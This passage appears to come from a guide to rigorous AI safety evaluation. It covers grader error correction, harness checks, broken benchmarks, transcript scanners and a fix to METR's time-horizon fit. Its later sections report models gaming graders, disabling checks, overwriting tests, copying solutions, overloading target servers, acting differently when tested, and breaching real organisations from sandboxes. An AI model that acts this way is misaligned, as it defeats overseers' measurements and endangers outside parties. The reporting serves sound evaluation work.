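A corrected rate of 0.63% says little without an interval, and the interval has to include the uncertainty about the grader as well as the uncertainty about the model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that does this. Write *f* for the flagged rate among *n* graded answers, *r* for the corrected rate, *sp* and *se* for specificity and sensitivity, and *m₀* and *m₁* for the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people have labelled. The variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately:

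variance = [*f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *r*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*) ÷ *m₀* + *r*² × *se*(1 − *se*) ÷ *m₁*] ÷ (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties in the flagged rate, specificity and sensitivity. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples.

With 10,000 graded answers, 1,500 harmless labels and 100 harmful ones, the interval runs from 0 to about 1.3%. The developer's best estimate is below 1%, but the claim is not secure because the interval includes rates above 1%. More than four fifths of the variance comes from specificity, and less than a hundredth from sensitivity. Bringing the upper end below 1% by adding only harmless labels would require people to label about 15,000 answers, more than the whole test contains.

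Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of answer. Their rule is:

*m₀* ÷ *m₁* ≈ (1 ÷ *f* − 1) × √((1 − *sp*) ÷ (1 − *se*))

In the example, the rule gives about 15 harmless labels for each harmful one, so 1,600 labels would divide into roughly 1,500 harmless and 100 harmful. Nobody knows the grader's error rates at the start, so a small pilot supplies rough values. The rule assumes sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1 and uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate. Here two thirds of the flags are false alarms, and the full variance formula would give nearly 40 harmless labels for each harmful one. The difference hardly affects the interval, because sensitivity contributes little to it.

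The method treats the human labels as correct, so the interval leaves out human error. It also assumes that the grader is as accurate on harmful answers in the validation set as on harmful answers in the test, and likewise for harmless ones. The proportion of harmful answers may differ between the two, so a developer can add harmful examples from elsewhere to the validation set. But if those examples are long and explicit, while the tested model's harmful answers are short and evasive, the measured sensitivity will be wrong for the test.

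The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in simulations with 1,000 graded answers, 200 labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it. Lee and colleagues then used the method to estimate the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%. None of these experiments tested a rate between 0 and 5%, where the developer's claim lies.

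A safety case often needs a yes or no more than an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that presumes the model is unsafe, with a true failure rate at or above the threshold. The test first converts the threshold into a flagged rate. With the developer's grader, a model that gives harmful answers exactly 1% of the time would have a flagged rate of 1.79%. The test then lowers this figure to allow for uncertainty in the graded sample and in both of the grader's error rates. With the same numbers of labels as before and a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the flagged rate would have to be below about 1.3%. The developer's model has a flagged rate of 1.5%, so it fails. To pass, its corrected rate would have to be about 0.4% or lower.

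### Graders that are too weak to correct

The correction divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. As J falls, the division magnifies every error in the other estimates. The MLCommons grader has a J of about 0.46. Even with 1,500 answers that humans labeled harmless, the uncertainty in its specificity alone would give the corrected rate a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points, which is too wide to support a claim that the rate is around 1%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cautions readers not to treat its absolute rates as precise, and it grades each system by comparison with a fixed reference.

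A weak grader causes further trouble when its errors differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. When the correction used one set of human labels for both models, it put the first model 33 points behind with one language model as judge and 22 points behind with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The raw scores also put the first model behind, but by less, so the correction increased the error. For one of the judges, J was 0.38 on the second model's answers and only 0.09 on the first's.

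The chat model's developer can avoid this mistake by labelling the chat model's own answers, but this cannot fix a grader whose J is close to zero. In that case, Fiedler advises weakening the claim. He also warns against trying several methods and choosing the one with the most favourable estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is an alternative to the correction formula for combining a few human labels with many automated ones. It directly estimates how far the grader's count is off, without using sensitivity and specificity. The International Network mentions PPI as a technique for making language-model graders more reliable.

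Suppose people label 1,600 answers drawn at random from the 10,000. If the error rates are as before, they find about 10 harmful answers, of which the grader flagged 8. The grader also flagged 16 harmless answers, so it flagged 24 in total, 14 more than the people found. That excess is 0.875% of the sample. PPI subtracts it from the flagged rate in the remaining 8,400 answers, which lowers the estimate from 1.5% to 0.625%.

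Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula unless the grader is perfect. A refinement called PPI++ does better still:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)

The "human rate" is the share of the labelled sample that people consider harmful. The weight λ determines how much the grader contributes. At 0 the estimate uses human labels alone, and at 1 it is ordinary PPI. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the variance smallest, which is about 0.28 in the example. Put into the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues, the example's figures give these results:

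| Method, with 1,600 random labels | Approximate 95% margin around 0.63% |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±0.73 points |
| Ordinary PPI | ±0.58 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.39 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.34 points |

These margins are rough because they depend on about ten harmful answers. A more exact interval for the human labels alone, with 10 harmful answers in 1,600, runs from 0.3% to 1.15%. The ranking still shows that two of the methods are less precise than ignoring the grader, because its false alarms outnumber the harmful answers and add more noise than information.

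Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own method. They work out when a corrected grader is more precise than the same number of human labels, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of answers. The advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50% and disappears when harm is rare, unless the grader is very accurate. At a true rate of 0.63%, a grader with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity above about 99.7%. None of the seven judges they tried met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although one did on an easier benchmark.

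Chen and colleagues simulated graders with sensitivities and specificities between 0.6 and 0.8. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. With the weakest graders, the correction formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the correction formula. The simulations did not include true rates below 10%, so they too do not test the developer's situation.

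Lee and colleagues object that PPI can give a biased estimate when the proportion of harmful answers differs between the labelled sample and the test. In their simulations, the correction formula stayed accurate under such a shift and PPI did not. This matters to a team that labels one set of answers and reuses it for months. It matters little for the developer, who draws the labelled answers at random from the test itself, so the proportions differ only by chance. PPI++ is the better choice in that design. The correction formula is still useful for planning, because it shows which of the grader's errors distorts the estimate most.

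*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for cases where human labels are very scarce. It estimates the true rate and the grader's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within limits that are set from the labelled sample and tighten as the sample grows. This reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that treats answers separately according to the grader's confidence. The drawback is some bias if the limits are wrong, which is awkward for a safety case because the bias could favour the claim.

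### Reading the unflagged answers

Improving the choice of which answers to label helps more than improving the estimator. Chen and colleagues' most efficient estimator uses the share of flagged answers that are harmful and the share of unflagged answers that are harmful. The first share is easy to measure, because people can read all 150 flagged answers. Measuring the second requires a large sample of the other 9,850 answers, because very few of them are harmful.

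If people read 3,000 unflagged answers at random and find nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share that the grader missed. If the true share were 0.1%, the chance of finding no harmful answer would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. A larger share would make a clean sample even less likely. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that harmful answers make up no more than about 0.1% of the unflagged ones. For any sample size *n* with no harmful answers in it:

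upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A limit of 0.1% means at most about 10 missed answers among the 9,850. Adding the 51 harmful answers among the flagged ones gives at most about 61, or 0.61% of the test. With a clean sample of 300, the limit would be 1%, or up to 98 missed answers, which would leave the claim undecided.

The rule applies only if the sample contains no harmful answers. One harmful answer among 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. With the 4 that the developer's annotators found, the best estimate is 13 missed answers and a total rate of 0.64%. The upper end of the interval is roughly 0.9% after allowing for chance in both the 3,000 and the original draw of 10,000 requests, so the claim holds, though not by much. The same 3,150 labels on a purely random sample would have given a margin of error about 50% wider, so using the grader saves some labelling here.

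The limit also depends on what share of harmful answers the readers recognise. If they recognise only half, finding none in a sample of 3,000 supports a limit of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. Mixing a few known harmful answers into what they read would show how many they catch.

Human labels can also replace the grader. If people label 300 random answers and find none harmful, the rule of three lets them claim a harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But a model with a true rate of 0.63% would produce no harmful answers in a sample that size only about 15% of the time, so many acceptable models would fail this test.

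### Whether 100 labels and a kappa of 0.6 are enough

Wattamwar and colleagues state a common rule for validating graders. Nobody should trust a language-model judge until people have labelled at least 100 examples and the judge's agreement with human experts reaches a Cohen's kappa of 0.6. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

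Chance agreement is the rate at which the grader and the human labeler would agree if each labeled the same share of items harmful as before but picked those items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate.

The validation in *SARSteer* would pass easily, even though its grader has a specificity of only 86%. Annotators labelled a stratified sample of 500 answers. The grader flagged 43 of the 314 answers they considered safe and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. Observed agreement is 90.8%, chance agreement is 51.2%, and kappa is 0.81. In a test where 1% of answers are harmful, a grader with these error rates would flag 14.5% of all answers, and its kappa would be about 0.11.

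Kappa therefore depends on how common harm is in the sample. When half of the sample is harmful, kappa equals Youden's J. The developer's grader would score 0.79 and pass on such a sample, but would score 0.47 and fail on one with harmful and harmless answers in their true proportions. Neither number measures whether the grader is good enough to support the claim. For example, a grader with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would score exactly 0.6 on a balanced sample, but would flag more than 20% of answers from a model whose answers are harmful 1% of the time.

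The other half of the rule is also unreliable. If 1% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 labeled answers contains one harmful answer on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. When a sample contains exactly one, the estimate of sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, and whether the grader passes can depend on that one answer. Suppose the grader flags one harmless answer in the sample. It passes with a kappa of 0.66 if it also flags the harmful answer, but fails with a kappa of about zero if it doesn't.

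One hundred labels are also too few to estimate specificity precisely. If the grader leaves 99 of 100 harmless answers unflagged, the 95% interval for its specificity is about 94.6% to 99.8%. If it flags 1.5% of all answers and its sensitivity is 80%, the corrected rate of harmful answers could be anywhere from 0 to about 1.65%.

The rule makes more sense for evaluating agents, which is the use Wattamwar and colleagues have in mind. If an agent fails 40% of its tasks, 100 random labels contain about 40 failures, enough to detect a very poor grader, although the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% is still about 12 points. A kappa of 0.6 from 100 labels provides almost no support for a claim about rare harm.

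Fiedler's guidance on reporting is more useful for such a claim. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, as well as the number of human labels and the model whose answers people labelled. The report should also state whether the rate is raw or corrected, by what method, and which sources of random variation its interval covers. The developer would therefore report the 150 flags, the 51 that people confirmed, the 4 harmful answers they found among 3,000 unflagged ones, and the final estimate of 0.64%.

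## Checking the evaluation harness

The estimate of 0.64% allows for the grader's mistakes and for chance, but it assumes that each of the 10,000 transcripts contains the answer the model would have given a member of the public. If the harness lost the second half of an answer, the annotators would read the same half as the grader and might well agree that it was harmless. Human labels therefore can't reveal this kind of fault, and the developer has to check the harness separately.

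### The parts of a harness and how they fail

A harness loads the tasks and puts each one into a prompt template, which is the fixed text around the request. It sends the result to the software that serves the model. If the model is an agent, the harness also runs a scaffold and a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can act. A scoring function passes the output to the grader and stores the label. These parts can all fail, and so can the limits and the log:

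| Part | Possible fault | How it shows | Effect on the 1% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loading | The harness skips requests with unusual characters | The log has fewer than 10,000 distinct requests | Favours the claim if the skipped requests are riskier |
| Prompt template | A safety instruction from an earlier experiment is still in the prompt | The full prompt differs from the released product's | Favours the claim |
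| Model serving | The provider applies an unexpected default setting | The recorded settings are blank or differ from the plan | Either direction |
| Scaffold | It splits up a request and loses part of it | Later model calls lack text from the request | Either direction |
| Sandbox | A tool is missing, or a file name gives away the test | Repeated error messages, or remarks about a test | Usually favours the claim |
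| Limits | The harness stops long answers early | Many transcripts end exactly at the limit | Favours the claim |
| Scoring function | It stores "harmless" when it can't read the grader's label | Stored labels differ from the grader's own log | Favours the claim |
| Log | Crashed runs leave no transcript | There are fewer transcripts than requests | Hides other faults |

The chat model in the example answers directly, so the scaffold and sandbox matter only if the developer gives it tools. Most of these faults favour the claim because a model that receives, does or writes less has fewer chances to cause harm.

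Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, compared the written reasoning of several models and found that the transcripts from GPT-5.4 contained none. The evaluation software had not set a reasoning effort level, so each provider applied its own default, which was "none" for GPT-5.4 and "high" for the other models. Santano noticed because the study was about reasoning, and had to drop GPT-5.4 from the results. A team that looked only at final answers could easily have compared a model that reasoned at length with one that did not reason, without noticing.

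A sandbox can also affect a model's behaviour by revealing that the model is being tested. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, contained a file path with the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, its score will make it seem safer than it is in ordinary use.

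Whether an error favours a safety claim depends on the kind of claim. A shortcut that lets an agent pass without the skill raises its score, which works against an argument from inability. But if the test is of a model that a company relies on to detect security flaws, a high score is reassuring, so the same shortcut favours the claim.

### Tests with known results

The most direct way to check a harness is to run something with a known correct result through it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) include this idea in the checklist they present in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They ask whether an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question (task validity), and whether the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded (outcome validity). When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven failed on task validity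 and seven on outcome validity.

A reference solution, one known to be correct, must pass. If it fails, every model will fail too, and the low score will look like evidence of inability. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had broken because websites had changed their layout or addresses since the benchmark's release. This lowered a leading open-source agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning reference solutions shortly before the evaluation would probably have exposed the problem.

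The developer of the chat model can similarly replace the model with a short script that returns a prepared harmful answer. The answer should be long, with the harmful part near the end. If it reaches the end of the chain labelled "harmful", the limits, the scoring function and the log have all handled it correctly. A few dozen such answers, of different lengths and formats, would take a day to prepare, and the developer could rerun them after every change to the harness.

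A harness must give a score of zero to an agent that does nothing or returns only empty answers. In the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these as successes if the agent leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed all of them and so scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent that copied the entire database into its reply scored 40%. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, a language-model judge accepted an empty reply as correct when the task had no answer.

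This check has to work differently in a test of harmful answers. A model that returns nothing gives no harmful answers, so it would meet the 1% threshold. The developer should therefore check that 10,000 empty answers produce an error message instead of a percentage. It also helps to include some ordinary requests that any working model would answer, such as how to boil an egg. Many empty or irrelevant replies to those would reveal a fault even if the harness reported no error.

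The harness must also fail wrong solutions. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast, correct code for graphics processors. Its grader ran the code on inputs with random values but the same shape and memory layout, so it passed code that would have failed on other inputs. As a result, the benchmark overestimated the share of correct solutions by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. Running the grader on deliberately faulty solutions would catch the first problem, but to catch the second, someone would have to try tampering with the tests from inside the sandbox.

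Zhu and colleagues also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One check looked for a command in a log without confirming that the command had run. Another kind of attack succeeded so consistently in trial runs that they suspected a bug, and they found that agents could trigger the success signal directly. The repairs lowered overestimated scores by 33 points. Surprisingly good results deserve as much suspicion as surprisingly bad ones, though people are less inclined to investigate a good result they wanted.

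The developer can also plant faults in the harness. A colleague could secretly shorten 50 answers, delete 20 transcripts and route 100 requests to a different model before the team runs its usual checks. Any fault the team misses should be rated hard to detect (TD3 in ISO 26262). This test is a better basis for the rating than the team's own confidence.

A small run on a public benchmark should come close to the published score, but this check only reveals large faults, such as a missing tool. If the published score is 80% and the developer runs 100 tasks, chance alone can move the result by about 8 points in either direction. The benchmark itself may also have faults, in which case a match only confirms that both teams have the same problem.

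### Broken tasks in published benchmarks

Three audits in 2026 found that such faults are common even in benchmarks that experts had already reviewed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The grader is a set of tests written for the original repair, and a model passes if its own repair passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular name for a function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description did not specify.

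The 59.4% applies only to the problems that a strong model struggled with, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An audit of failures also misses tests that are too lenient, though it finds those that are too strict. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without correctly fixing them.

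OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory, because the projects are public and were probably in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Strict tests lowered scores on this benchmark while memorised solutions raised them, and nobody can separate the two effects from the total score.

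OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks), while engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering the solution or getting incomplete work past a weak test.

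Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the audit would miss any problems the filter missed, just as reading only flagged answers would. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. That range is not directly comparable with OpenAI's total, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

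FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had errors despite vetting by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied, the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models largely the same.

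Someone choosing the best model for a job could have used the old version of FrontierMath without much harm. But a safety case usually compares one model with a fixed threshold, so a general rise in scores could change its conclusion. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. For an argument from inability, the most useful precaution is to have experts check every task the model failed, because those failures are the evidence. The tasks it passed also need a spot check.

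### How a scaffold changes a safety score

Harnesses can greatly change a capability score. ARC Prize scored the same model at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Evidence about safety scores is harder to find. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks measuring social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total. Gringras registered the plan in advance and treated average differences under 2 percentage points as negligible.

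ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions, and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task among several model calls and combines their replies. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

Much of this drop seems to come from lost information. Many of the questions were multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split a question among workers. Gringras checked 150 inputs to the splitting step and found options in 75 of them, but no more than five still had them at any given worker position. Without the options, the workers answered an open question, and a final call had to turn their replies into a choice among options the workers had never seen.

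Question format has a large effect even without a scaffold. When Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options, the share of safe answers was higher without options, by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points on the sycophancy benchmark. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the gap combines any effects of the question format and the scoring method, and doesn't show that the models became safer.

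The averages also hide differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the overall variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but a test without map-reduce would have badly misled a team deploying Opus 4.6 with it.

The study covers fairly mild risks, and Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it, so an independent replication would be valuable. Its advice to test each configuration that people will use is still sound. For the developer, this means running the chat model with the released product's own instructions, filters and settings. It also means reading the text that reaches the model in a few dozen runs, since the lost answer options would have been obvious to anyone who looked.

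### Reading transcripts and building a scanner

Known-result tests find the faults that somebody thought to test for. To find others, people have to read transcripts. Dubois and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the evaluation organisation METR, NIST's centre for AI standards and elsewhere, recommend seven steps: defining the purpose of the analysis, organising the logs, exploring them by hand, narrowing the question, building a scanner, validating it and using the results. A scanner is any automated method for finding a pattern in transcripts, such as a simple word search or a language model with written instructions.

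Their running example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from competitions. An agent attempted each challenge ten times, and its scores were unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the failures and saw that the agent had sometimes declined to take a key step, calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A team that skipped this step could have reported the low scores as evidence that the model lacked dangerous skills.

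Refusals like these weaken an argument from inability, because the model may have the skill and someone who gets around the refusal could use it. They are evidence for a different claim, that the model is unwilling to help with attacks. A score that mixes refusals with genuine failures doesn't properly support either claim.

The researchers first tried to measure how common the refusals were by searching for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways and the wording changes from one generation to the next. Similarly, a keyword-based refusal classifier would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings in Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

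Dubois and colleagues then wrote a scanner that uses a language model to sort transcripts into four groups: no refusal, partial refusal with real progress, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task itself instead of classifying the transcript. Clearer instructions fixed this. Like any other grader, the scanner then needed human labels for both flagged and unflagged transcripts.

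The researchers labelled a quarter of their transcripts and report an F1 score of 0.998 for deciding whether a refusal occurred. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged transcripts that deserved the flag, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The result is impressive, but it's not clear which model it applies to, because the guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model and then credits the score to Sonnet 4. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner against the same labels again. A fresh sample would have been a better test of the revised scanner. The guide says that a scanner needs validating again whenever its model changes, and that nobody yet knows how large a validation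 sample should be.

Other patterns are much harder to find than refusals. Santano built a scanner for transcripts in which the model's stated reasoning does not fit its answer, and tested it on 60 labelled transcripts. Its precision was 0.96, but its recall was only 0.71, and it missed all five transcripts with contradictory reasoning. A developer therefore learns fairly little when such a scanner finds nothing. Santano made many of the examples by adding faults to real transcripts, so the scanner could perform differently on naturally occurring faults.

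Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a mixture of random and suspicious transcripts. Suspicious ones include runs that hit a limit, successes after very few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. For the chat model, the developer might read 100 transcripts at random, the 50 longest answers, the 50 shortest, and every run with an error message. Wynne and Ududec of AISI did this kind of review on safety tests of agents and found both refusals and faults in tool use, as they report in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

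Agents make this work much harder. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe one research task that produced almost 13 million tokens (fragments of words), too many for anyone to read. Sub-agents, working on tasks delegated by the main agent, produced 89% of them. The team's software arranges the events of a run on a timeline and links each automated label to the passage it describes, so that a reviewer can check it. They caution that agreement between several language models shows that a label is repeatable, but only a comparison with something like an expert's judgement can show that it is right. Analysts also make many choices, such as which model to use and how to divide up the transcript, which can lead to a finding that another team would not reproduce. Writing these choices down before the analysis would reduce the problem.

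### Cheating and containment

Some of the most misleading transcripts are those scored as successes. In 2025, CAISI, a NIST centre since renamed, searched its old transcripts for cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the task works in practice, whether or not the model intends to deceive. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where a model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where a model satisfies the automated grader without doing the task.

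NIST found both kinds of cheating. Models searched the web for published solutions to Cybench challenges. One model that was supposed to repair a failing check in a program disabled the check instead. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, several models knocked the target server offline by overloading it instead of exploiting the intended weakness. Cheating led to a successful solution in at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts, about 0.3% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts (0.1% by looking up newer code and 0.2% by gaming the grader) and 4.8% of CVE-Bench transcripts. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model tested tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded.

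CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. Three language models read each transcript with a list of known ways to cheat and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case. According to NIST, the reviewers became more reliable when they also received the intended solution, presumably because it made shortcuts easier to recognise. People did not check the unflagged transcripts in the same way, so the percentages are lower bounds.

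Rates on other benchmarks can be far higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, says an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools, found that 63% of one model's successes on that benchmark came from retrieving the existing fix. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model lost far fewer than 63% of its successes, which suggests that it could have solved many of those tasks anyway. This account of the audit is second-hand, and Cursor has its own competing models.

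An evaluator can also test for cheating with tasks that can't be solved honestly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often. A harness that was adequate for one model may therefore be too weak for a more capable successor.

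Evaluators should be careful about which runs they discard. Removing runs in which a model overloaded the server makes CVE-Bench more accurate, because overloading a server does not show the skill the benchmark was designed to measure. But those runs still count against a safety claim that the model cannot disrupt a server.

The sandbox also protects the outside world, but it can fail. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the same month, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the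 evaluation's scorer worked. A leak like this endangers other people and spoils the measurement, since a model that can reach the internet may find the answers there. Evaluators should test isolation before each run and after every configuration change. They can run a harmless script inside the sandbox that tries to reach the grader's files, any stored passwords and an outside address they control. Every attempt should fail and set off an alarm, and if one succeeds, the evaluation should not start.

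## Checking the analysis code

Faults in the analysis code can distort the estimate of 0.64% and the interval around it, even when the harness is sound and the grader's accuracy is known. Sometimes the code does not match its specification. For example, it might count crashed runs as harmless when the developer had decided to exclude them. Verification should catch this kind of error.

In other cases the code follows its specification, but the specification assumes something untrue about the data. The usual formula for a margin of error, for example, treats every answer as independent. Suppose the developer had sent 1,000 requests ten times each, and the model had treated each request the same way every time. The formula would give a margin of about 0.16 percentage points around 0.64%, but the data would contain only as much information as 1,000 answers. The real margin would be about 0.5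 points, enough to put the claim in doubt.

Two competent analysts can also make different defensible choices and reach different answers. If 40 of the 10,000 runs crashed, one analyst might leave them out and report 0.64%, while a more cautious one might count them all as harmful and report 1.04%. Debugging can't settle this disagreement, and the reader of a safety case needs to know about it.

### METR's correction of March 2026

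All three problems have affected METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measurements in AI. METR gives models about 230 tasks, most of them in software, and records which ones they complete. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A safety case might use this figure to argue that a model can't carry out a long and dangerous project.

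In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR describes the curve that it fits to each model's results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 50%) and β is the slope. A larger β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The program should choose the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

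Until 3 March 2026, the program maximised a different quantity:

*C* × (log-likelihood of the results) − β², with *C* = 10

Because β² grows with the slope, the penalty made the fitted curve flatter and its fit to the data slightly worse. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to stop a curve from following noise in a small dataset, but METR had no good reason to pull the slope towards zero and calls the penalty a mistake. The corrected program sets *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

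Flattening the curve lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. With or without the penalty, the fitted curve has to match the model's average success rate, so a flatter curve pivots around a point somewhere in the middle of the data. A strong model passes most tasks, so its curve crosses 50% to the right of the pivot, among the longest tasks, and flattening moves the crossing further right. For a weak model, the crossing is to the left of the pivot and moves further left.

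Suppose a strong model passes 75% of one-hour tasks, and its curve still passes through that point when the slope changes. Its 50% horizon is 5.4 hours with a slope of 0.65 and 6.2 hours, or 15% longer, with a slope of 0.60. If a weak model passes 25% of one-hour tasks, the same change in slope shortens its horizon from about 11 minutes to less than 10. In METR's real data, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

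METR also reports an 80% horizon, which it calculates from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 0.8 gives about 2.1 hours. The penalty therefore tended to make 80% horizons too short for both weak and strong models.

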